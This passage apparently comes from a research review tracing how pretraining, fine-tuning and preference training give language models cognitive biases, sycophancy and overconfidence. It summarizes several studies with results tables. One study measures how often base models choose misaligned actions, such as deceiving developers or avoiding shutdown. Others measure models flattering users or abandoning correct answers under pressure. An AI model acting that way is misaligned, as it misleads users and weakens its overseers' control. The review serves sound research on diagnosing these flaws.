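Two training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce different flaws, because the seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Nautiyal's model gave the trained response on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts in three runs with identical settings. If each run had used a different dataset, a researcher might have attributed the 60-point difference between the highest and lowest rates to the data.

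Itzhak and colleagues measured this variation for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring the status quo or judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. They scored each bias by comparing the model's answers to matched prompts with and without an element that should trigger it. To test anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget the model would allocate, and in one version first asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people, and 0 means it shows no bias.

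The researchers fine-tuned each model three times on the same data. General knowledge hardly changed between runs, but some biases changed sign. One model's scores for status quo bias were −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. Averages over the three runs were steadier, and correlated at 0.49 and 0.59 with the biases of the two officially released models they were imitating. Repeating runs shows how large a difference between two datasets must be to exceed the variation between runs, though it does not identify the source of a bias.

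### Swapping datasets

In their main experiment, Itzhak and colleagues used a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned each of several base models on each of several datasets to see whether a flaw follows the base model or the dataset. The base models were OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The datasets, both made up of instructions with example responses, were Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan, which collects more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The team chose these models because their official fine-tuned versions, OLMo trained on Tulu-2 and T5 trained on Flan, had opposite biases on some tests. They trained each combination of model and dataset with three seeds, for a total of twelve models.

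If biases come from the instruction data, models that share a dataset should have similar biases whatever their base, whereas if biases come from pretraining, the similarity should be among models that share a base. The researchers measured the distances between the models' lists of 32 scores. They summarized these distances with the silhouette score, which compares each model's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

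| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per test scenario | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The distances are for one score per bias. Grouping by base model fits better on every measure. An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without information about their training also split them by base model, with two exceptions. The team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and a second dataset. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases and that instruction tuning makes smaller adjustments.

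The advantage of the base model is real but modest. Two models with different bases were only about 12% further apart than two with the same base, and a silhouette of 0.104 is still close to 0. The comparison also concerns the overall pattern of biases. It does not measure how much either factor changed any one of them, and individual biases can depart from the pattern. The team's appendix gives the scores for each bias, and two of them contrast sharply when averaged over seeds:

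| | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias varies with the base model, regardless of the dataset used afterward, but loss aversion varies with the dataset. All six models trained on Tulu-2 scored higher on loss aversion than all six trained on Flan. With 32 biases tested, one such split could be luck, but the example shows why a result about the whole pattern of biases should not replace a test of the specific flaw. None of the 32 biases is sycophancy, overconfidence or reward hacking, and none of the twelve models had preference training.

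"Pretraining" also covers several differences between the two base models. OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, and any of these could explain why their descendants differ. To save computing power, the team cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Both choices might have limited how much fine-tuning could change a base model. The Llama and Mistral models went through full fine-tuning, which makes LoRA a less likely explanation, but that comparison includes only six models, and the team had no control over how their developers trained them.

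### Changing the pretraining data

The most direct test of pretraining as a source is to change its data and keep everything else the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models of 6.9 billion parameters that each took about 20,000 hours of processor time to train. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from text about AI systems that misbehave. They trained one model on ordinary web text and a second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two received ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

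The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. They based the invented documents on one set of these scenarios and left a second set out.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
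|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through identical SFT and DPO. On the first set of scenarios, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on documents about aligned AI did so 9% of the time. The gap shrank from 36 points to 25.

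Removing discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate by 14 points, which suggests that something in ordinary web text had been contributing to the flaw. Adding documents about aligned AI lowered it by 36 points, but this isn't evidence that their absence caused the flaw, just as aspirin relieving a headache isn't evidence that a lack of aspirin caused it. The drop does show that developers can reduce the flaw during pretraining, whatever its source.

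The documents about misaligned AI raised the base model's rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 51%, but after post-training, that model chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, the effect of the pretraining data depends on later training, and anyone comparing only the base models would have got its direction wrong.

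Tice and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they could not measure the variation between seeds. A gap of 25 or 36 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point rise and its later reversal are less certain. The test also had the model choose between two written options, which is quite different from how an assistant behaves in use. Adding documents about aligned AI only in the last 1% of base-model training left the post-trained model with a rate of 15.2%, close to the 13.2% from adding them throughout. An effect attributed to pretraining can therefore come from a small amount of text at the very end of it.

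### Why a flaw may have no fixed share from pretraining

Once researchers know that two training stages both contributed to a flaw, they may want to know how much came from each. Suppose a laboratory trains four models, one with flawed pretraining data, one with flawed preference training, one with both and one with neither, and measures how often each is sycophantic.

| | Sound preference training | Flawed preference training |
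|---|---|---|
| Sound pretraining | 5% | 15% |
| Flawed pretraining | 10% | 60% |

Together, the two causes raise the rate from 5% to 60%, an increase of 55 points. If the laboratory counts pretraining first, it attributes 5 points to pretraining (the rise from 5% to 10%) and the remaining 50 to preference training. If it counts preference training first, it attributes 10 points to that stage and 45 to pretraining (the rise from 15% to 60%). Changing only the order of counting moves pretraining's share of the increase from 9% to 82%.

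A common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes can be counted. It assigns (5 + 45) / 2 = 25 points to pretraining and (50 + 10) / 2 = 30 to preference training. These figures add up to 55 and don't depend on an arbitrary order, but a developer could not observe either effect. For example, correcting the pretraining data would lower the rate by 45 points if preference training stayed flawed and by 5 if it was also corrected.

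The shares depend on the order of counting because the causes interact. If their effects added up, the fourth model would be sycophantic 5 + 5 + 10 = 20% of the time. The other 40 points of its 60% rate occur only when both causes are present. Switching to log-odds does not remove the dependence on order here, because effects that added up on that scale would give a rate of about 27%, still far below 60%.

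Geneticists had this argument about genes and environments. Lewontin's *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) compares the problem to building a wall. When two men each lay bricks, a count of the bricks shows how much of the wall each man built. When one man lays all the bricks and the other prepares the mortar, comparing the amounts of brick and mortar does not show who contributed more.

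Statisticians often ask instead how much of the variation across a population goes with each cause. Lewontin objected that the answer depends on which combinations of causes are common in that population. With the four rates above, if a collection contains equal numbers of the four kinds of model, pretraining accounts for 32% of the variance in sycophancy rates, preference training for 47% and the interaction for 21%. If instead 90% of the models have flawed pretraining, and half of the models in each pretraining group have flawed preference training, pretraining's share falls to 9% and preference training's rises to 85%. Each kind of training affects a model exactly as before, and pretraining explains less of the variance only because it varies less across the models.

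Lewontin thought such shares had no use for finding causes in human genetics. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, accepts most of his argument but rejects that conclusion, because a share can be a meaningful fact about one population as long as nobody mistakes it for a fact about the trait. A developer whose models all share a base model could reasonably ask how much of the variation among them comes from preference data. The answer would not apply to a developer who uses several base models.

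In experiments on interventions, a label such as "sycophancy from preference training" is therefore ambiguous when the causes interact. The model's 60% rate would fall to 10% with sound preference training and to 15% with sound pretraining, so by the counterfactual definition each stage is a source of most of the flaw. Reporting all four rates avoids the ambiguity, and researchers who cannot train all four models can at least state what they held fixed.

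Lewontin mainly argued against the belief that the share of a trait's variation due to genes indicates how well a change in environment would work. All of a trait's present variation may come from genes, and the trait may still disappear after a simple environmental change that nobody has tried. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that, since biases follow the base model, developers may do better to address them in pretraining than afterward. Their clusters cannot establish this because they compared only two instruction datasets, neither of which they had designed to reduce the biases. A third dataset might remove a bias that came entirely from pretraining.

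## Why studies disagree about the source of sycophancy

Researchers have placed the source of sycophancy in pretraining, in SFT and in preference training, sometimes after testing the same models. Many of these disagreements arise because the tests measure different behaviors. Others come from differences between developers' training recipes, and a few still have no good explanation.

### The early disagreement

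Yao and colleagues recount the early evidence. Perez and colleagues (2022) reported that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither added to nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters or more, and found that instruction tuning increased it. But when the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of Perez's opinion tests on OpenAI's models, the base models were at most slightly sycophantic, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

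Sharma and colleagues (2023) pointed to human preferences as a source of sycophancy. They found sycophancy in five leading assistants, then analyzed human comparisons of responses that Anthropic had released. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one.

Preference training became the usual explanation for sycophancy, although Yang and colleagues point out that researchers rarely tested it against earlier training stages. Sharma's analysis explains why sycophancy might grow during preference training, but it does not show how sycophantic the models were beforehand.

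### Sycophancy at each stage of three open models

To find out, Yang and colleagues tested the checkpoints of three models whose developers published their training recipes: SmolLM3 3B from Hugging Face, OLMo 3 7B, and Tülu 3 8B, which the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. They used three published tests:

- SycEval measures how often a model drops a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user argues for a wrong one.
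- The opinion test, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model sides with a view the user has just expressed. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice. It measures how often a model validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
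| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

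In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The team concludes that sycophancy mostly arises in pretraining and SFT, and that preference training plays a secondary role.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training, because a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above neutral after SFT and 42.0 after preference training, which makes the SFT share 83%. The results also differed by recipe. Three of the four increases came from OLMo 3, whose score rose on every test, while the other two models had one increase in six comparisons.

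Sycophancy can also grow after preference training. The largest such increase in the table is OLMo 3's, from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test during RLVR, a stage meant to reward verifiably correct answers.

The SycEval scores combine results on mathematics and medical questions, which moved in opposite directions. Between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, the sycophancy rate on mathematics fell by 27 to 30 points in every model family, while the rate on medical questions rose by 3 to 20 points. A test with more medical questions could therefore have shown that SFT made models more likely to give in.

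Yang and colleagues also searched the training data, using a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes sycophantic from non-sycophantic answers. SFT and preference examples scored about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The researchers acknowledge that these scores do not establish causes. The direction also may not measure only sycophancy, since a typical example from Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset is an arithmetic problem about the cost of a family swimming trip.

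### Deference and capitulation

Yao and colleagues traced deference and capitulation separately in five model families, using the measures of firmness and push described earlier.

Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The researchers varied who suggested an answer and how insistently, then ranked the suggestions by how far each moved the model. For example, a professor's suggestion moved base models further than one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. The researchers made ten of these comparisons for each model family on each of four datasets. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same suggestion moved both the base model and its released descendant further.

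Post-training mainly changed the size of the differences. In most of the base models, an endorsement of an option by a professor or the user raised its log-odds by about one unit more than a bare mention did. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, this difference was two to four units. In the Llama 3.1 family, post-training hardly changed it.

Capitulation followed a different pattern. After the model answered, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or another answer. The three base models that could be tested this way mostly kept their correct answers. They abandoned at most 20% in nearly every band of firmness, and almost none of their firmest answers. Every post-trained model abandoned more than its base model at the same firmness. The released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and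 52% of their firmest. The exception was one dataset of two-option questions, on which base models gave way too.

This capitulation was already present after SFT, so preference training cannot be its only source. In Tülu 3, it was most frequent at the SFT checkpoint and DPO reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it increased at each stage.

Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. The post-trained models followed "I think the answer is B" on 12% to 52% of the questions they knew the answer to when it came with the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers at every stage after pretraining.

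### Why base models hold out in one test and give in in the other

The two studies appear to contradict each other. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up 59% to 78% of their correct answers, more than the SFT models trained from them did. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly kept their correct answers.

One base model, Llama 3.1 8B, appears in both studies. It gave way in 59% of cases on SycEval. In the other study it rarely gave in to a bare objection, but it switched on about half of the questions when the user named a wrong answer. Every SycEval rebuttal names a wrong answer, so the two results for this model are close once the user's message is similar. The tests differ in other ways too:

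| | SycEval as run by Yang and colleagues | Conversation test of Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Names a wrong answer, often with a claim of expertise, an argument or an invented citation | A bare objection, or a plain suggestion of a wrong answer |
| Timing | Half before the model answers, half after | Always after the model answers |
| Format for base models | Plain text, with the label "Revised Answer:" after a rebuttal | Chat format |
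| Scoring | A judge model reads the full answer | The researchers read the probability of each answer letter |
| Control for firmness | None | Compares models at equal firmness |

Half of the SycEval rebuttals come before the model has answered, so the benchmark's score mixes deference to a claim in the prompt with capitulation, where the model abandons an answer it has already given. A typical early rebuttal states that the answer to the following question is X. If base models readily defer to claims in a prompt, the work of Yao and colleagues would predict a high score on this half.

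The label "Revised Answer:" may raise the base models' scores further. A base model continues text, and the text after such a label usually contains a changed answer. The post-trained models received the rebuttal as an ordinary chat message, without the label.

SycEval counts any change from a correct answer to an incorrect one as sycophancy, but a weak model may solve a mathematics problem on the first attempt and fail on the second whatever the user says. The test has no neutral follow-up to measure how often this happens. The scoring error could be large, since Huang and Cai found that an OLMo 3 pretraining checkpoint changed its verdict nearly half the time after a neutral remark.

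The studies also excluded different cases. SycEval tests each checkpoint with these rebuttals only on questions it first answered correctly, so the scores before and after SFT come from different sets of questions. Yao and colleagues' finding about base models applies only to those that could follow the conversation, and OLMo 2's could not.

Finally, post-training also makes answers firmer, so the fall in SycEval scores from base model to SFT doesn't necessarily mean that users had less influence. Both studies can be right about what they measured, because base models often follow a claim that a particular answer is correct but seldom abandon an answer just because someone objects.

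### How a learned reward comes to favor agreement

Preference training may amplify sycophancy that a model already has. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the standard form of RLHF, which raises the reward r while penalizing drift from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β means that training gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty.

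Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the model's responses that agree with the user before preference training, and p′ the share afterward. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing responses and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. It follows that:

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × m₁ / m₀

Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Suppose m₁/m₀ is 2.7, which adds one unit of log-odds. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. This kind of preference training amplifies an existing tendency to agree but has little effect where the model almost never agrees.

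When training is gentle, agreement rises if agreeing responses earn a higher reward on average. When training is strong, a few very high rewards can outweigh a lower average. Suppose every correction earns 1, while agreeing responses earn 0 nine times in ten and 5 one time in ten. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and at β = 0.1 agreement falls. But at β = 1, m₁ is about 15.7 and m₀ about 2.7, so agreement rises sharply.

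A reward model can favor agreement because the people who compared responses favored it. Shapira and colleagues take all pairs in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that a rater picks the agreeing one. If the reward model fits the raters' choices perfectly, agreeing responses get higher rewards on average than correcting ones exactly when this average is positive.

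Correction can get a higher reward than agreement even when raters favor agreement in most pairs. For example, if the agreeing response has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs and a 1% chance in the tenth, its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so correction gets the higher reward.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive or because they share the user's mistake. The researchers therefore conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people rate responses to their own prompts. The thumbs-up ratings used in OpenAI's April 2025 update were collected this way, but the conjecture remains untested.

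To see how common the condition is, the team used factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They then sampled several responses to each prompt from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing responses received higher rewards and fell on the others. This supports the prediction, but selecting for a reward that scores agreement higher would naturally increase agreement. The experiment also selected among finished responses without training the model. In a separate comparison, an RLHF-trained model was more sycophantic than its SFT counterpart.

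The result helps explain why preference training raises some sycophancy scores and lowers others. The average effect of training depends on how many prompts have a reward that favors agreement, and on how strongly the reward favors it. The same analysis yields a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to stop preference training from increasing it. This penalty would not remove sycophancy the model already had.

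### Preference data that increase capitulation without examples of it

Preference training can produce sycophancy even without biased raters. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced an increase in OLMo 3 7B's sycophancy to the models that wrote the responses in its preference data.

The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly, followed by 11 challenges that didn't suggest another answer, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." OLMo 3 gave up 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed stable through RLVR.

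In about half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred response, and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to a challenge. When the researchers trained on this half alone, the resulting model gave in 35% of the time. When they kept the same prompts and responses but swapped the preferred and rejected labels, the rate fell to 0.6%. Because only the labels differed, this is strong causal evidence that the preference data determined how often the model gave in.

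Yet the data contained no clear examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn. A text search found only 11 in which the user made a factual correction, and none of these showed sycophantic agreement. The labels also didn't favor agreement in general, since 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a stance in the prompt. When just one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

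According to the researchers, DPO in effect rewards responses that the preferred writer is more likely to produce than the rejected writer. If the preferred writer also gives in more often, the model can learn to do the same from responses unrelated to giving in. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' capitulation rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the models gave in.

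However, larger models usually gave in more, and they also tended to be more capable. The correlation alone cannot show whether the models directly learned to give in or learned something else that comes with being larger.

The contrast between preferred and rejected responses mattered. SFT on only the preferred responses produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other methods that learn from both kinds of response produced at least as large an increase as DPO. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs, chosen by Goodfire's method, did not reduce the behavior.

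The mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe may therefore have operated only partly in OLMo 3. An implicit reward that favored giving in could have amplified that tendency, but the preference labels did not show the bias toward agreement that Shapira and colleagues attribute to human raters.

The same study helps to separate recipes from tests. In Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a varied pool of models, capitulation fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues rewrote Tülu 3's preference data with the two Qwen models, it more than doubled. Other researchers found the same contrast between the two families:

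| Measure of giving in | Effect of DPO in the OLMo family | Effect of DPO in Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues: challenges without an alternative | Rises from 12% to 32% (OLMo 3) | Falls slightly |
| Yang and colleagues: SycEval | Rises from 60.5% to 63.8% (OLMo 3) | Falls from 50.9% to 45.1% |
| Yao and colleagues: bare objection at equal firmness | Rises (OLMo 2) | Falls |

The studies agree on the direction of the effect, so whether preference training increases capitulation seems to depend on the training recipe. They disagree on the size of the increase in OLMo 3. Capitulation rose from 12% to 32% under bare challenges, but only from 60.5% to 63.8% under arguments for a specific answer. A ceiling effect cannot explain this difference, because the first rise is about 1.2 units of log-odds and the second is about 0.14. The preference data apparently changed the model's response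 to bare challenges much more than its response to arguments for a specific answer.

### Base models that have already learned from assistants

Base models have often already learned to behave like assistants, although studies that compare them with their descendants assume they have not. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five model families with seven kinds of misleading cue. These included a user's suggestion, an irrelevant argument, worked examples with wrong answers, and a false record of the model's earlier answer.

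In four model families, the base model followed the cue on only 0.2% to 4% as many questions as its instruction-tuned version. Because these percentages compare counts, a base model that knew fewer answers would score lower simply because it had fewer correct answers to abandon. But for OLMo 2, the researchers also report the rate among questions the model knew, which rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning.

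The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model followed the cue on 5,580 questions, compared with about 3,680 for its instruction-tuned version. Qwen2.5's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have contributed, but they could not test it.

Huang and Cai measured a similar effect in more detail in OLMo 3. They compared how often the model changed its verdict on a moral question when the user stated the opposite opinion and when the user made a neutral remark. The difference was 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining and rose to 59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced instructions and example answers.

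The timing suggests that the instruction data were responsible, but other parts of the data changed too. In Apertus, an open Swiss model, the difference stayed low throughout pretraining even though the data included some instruction-style text. It rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

SFT data can likewise carry the effects of preference training. Yang and colleagues note that advanced assistants that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the SFT data for their three models. If a model learns sycophancy by imitating these assistants, the immediate source is SFT, but different preference training of the assistants might have prevented it. Comparing the new model's checkpoints cannot show whether it would have.

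### The amount of sycophancy and where it appears

How often a model gives in and which questions it gives in on can have different sources. In most of the 30 model histories that Huang and Cai followed, sycophancy was present before post-training. From base model to release, its average strength typically rose or fell by only 11 percentage points.

The pattern across questions changed much more. The researchers tested how well each checkpoint could predict how strongly an opposing opinion would move the released model on each question. They first predicted this from the checkpoint's behavior without pressure, then added its response to pressure and recorded how much of the remaining error disappeared. Across six released models, adding the base model's response removed at most 15% of that error, and adding the response of the released model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%. Adding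 the response of another model trained from the same base model by a different route removed at most 44%.

Hermes 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistant share a base model. Both judged a test story whose narrator put peanuts in a friend's cookies because the friend had a deadly nut allergy. An opposing opinion raised the probability of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's assistant.

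Pretraining might therefore explain most of a model's average severity while post-training determines where the flaw appears.

### Disagreements that remain

The distinction between deference and capitulation does not explain every conflict between studies. Gupta and colleagues tested suggestions that came with the question and found that most base models rarely changed their answers. Yao and colleagues tested the same kind of suggestion on some of the same models, but found that base models changed their answers more often than their post-trained versions did.

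Averaging over cues may explain part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues used 25 combinations of cue and dataset, and only 4 of them involved user suggestions. If the combinations were similar in size, OLMo 2's base model could have followed a third of the user suggestions, ignored every other cue, and still had an overall rate of about 5%. This fits the internal activity of base models, which showed a clear trace of an explicit suggestion but almost none of the other cues.

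But averaging cannot explain the Llama 3.1 result, because its base model followed a cue only 11 times in the whole test. The model may have answered few questions correctly in that prompt format, which would have left few correct answers for a cue to change. The chat format alone seems unlikely to be the cause, because Yao and colleagues found that suggestions still swayed base models in that format.

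Studies also disagree about what makes models give in to bare objections. Yao and colleagues cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare objection. Huang and Cai likewise found that OLMo 3 began to give in to bare objections during midtraining.

Their test used moral verdicts that the researchers had written into the conversation, and a model may switch more easily from a verdict it would not have given than from its own answer. OLMo 3's base model had also been trained on instruction data. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same base models, so it is unclear which of these differences matters.

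The oldest conflict, between Perez and nostalgebraist, is also unresolved. Both used the same kind of opinion test on base models, so they were not measuring different behaviors. The three open base models that Yang and colleagues tested sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, which is well above neutral and closer to Perez's result. The OpenAI base models that nostalgebraist tested may have differed because of their pretraining data, which OpenAI has not published.

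## What each training stage does to overconfidence

Researchers agree more about the source of overconfidence than about that of sycophancy. Post-training makes the probabilities that a model assigns to its answers much less reliable, and experiments have linked part of this effect to particular rewards. But an apparent difference between training stages can also result from how a study measures the model's confidence or how difficult its questions are.

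### Two measures of miscalibration

The simplest measure of overconfidence is a model's mean confidence minus its accuracy. Because this gap is an average, overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

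Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The table shows a model that answers 100 questions.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | −10 points |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | +20 points |

The model's mean confidence is 78% and its accuracy is 74%, so the gap is 4 points. Its ECE is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 12 points. ECE is never smaller than the gap, and the two are equal when a model is overconfident in every bin. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a study of overconfidence should report the gap as well.

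Neither number measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that was 74% confident in every answer above would have a gap of zero and an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be useless for finding its mistakes. Researchers measure this separation with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

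### Confidence in probabilities and confidence in words

The confidence a model states often differs from the confidence implied by its probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, then either asked the model whether it was correct and read the probability of "true", or asked for its confidence as a percentage. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

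| | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.3 points | 52.1 points |
| Post-trained model, chat format | 31.8 points | 67.7 points |

Post-training made calibration worse by about 28 points on one measure and 16 on the other. A study might read probabilities from the base model, because it is poor at answering questions about itself, but ask the post-trained model for a percentage. That study would report that calibration worsened by 63 points, mostly because of the change of measure. A study that asked the base model for a percentage and read probabilities from the post-trained model would report that post-training improved calibration by 20 points.

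The claim that base models are well calibrated therefore holds only for the probabilities they assign to answers. When the six base models in this comparison stated a percentage, their ECE ranged from 17 to 52 points. Any stated overconfidence that post-training adds is therefore on top of a flaw base models already have.

For models that reason before answering, when confidence is measured also matters. Once a model has written that the answer must be C, it is almost certain to output C next, however doubtful its reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that the point at which confidence is reliable depends on the kind of post-training. The model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly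 calibrated before it began reasoning, while SFT preserved useful information about confidence during the reasoning. Measuring confidence only at the end would miss this difference.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

The view that post-training harms calibration goes back to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that base models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF made calibration worse even when accuracy improved. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say earlier studies had tested post-trained models only in chat format, so the format could have caused the poorer calibration.

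To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, they tested six pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They gave each post-trained model the questions twice, once in its chat format and once in the plain text that the base model received. Average ECE, calculated from the probabilities of the answer letters, was 6.2 points for the base models, 19.3 for the post-trained models in plain text and 22.0 in chat format. On average, then, most of the increase came from post-training, though in Llama 3.1 8B the chat format accounted for about half of it.

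In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the most harmful errors, which are wrong answers to which a model assigns an average probability of at least 95% per token. Across five model pairs and about 22,000 factual questions, these errors were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. When the base models were this confident, they were wrong 3% to 4% of the time, about what good calibration would predict, while the post-trained models were wrong 11% to 26% of the time.

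They also removed the chat format for three pairs:

| Near-certain wrong answers | Base model | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the changes to the weights explain most of the effect, because the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many of these errors in plain text. Their counts support a weaker claim, since removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two thirds for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The format may matter more here than in the ECE results because a small rise in confidence can push many answers over the 95% threshold. In both studies, post-training did harm even without the chat format, but how much the format added depended on the model and the measure.

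### Trusting an answer more as its own

The chat format has another effect on confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the post-trained models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by an average of 16 points for the probability of "true", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern.

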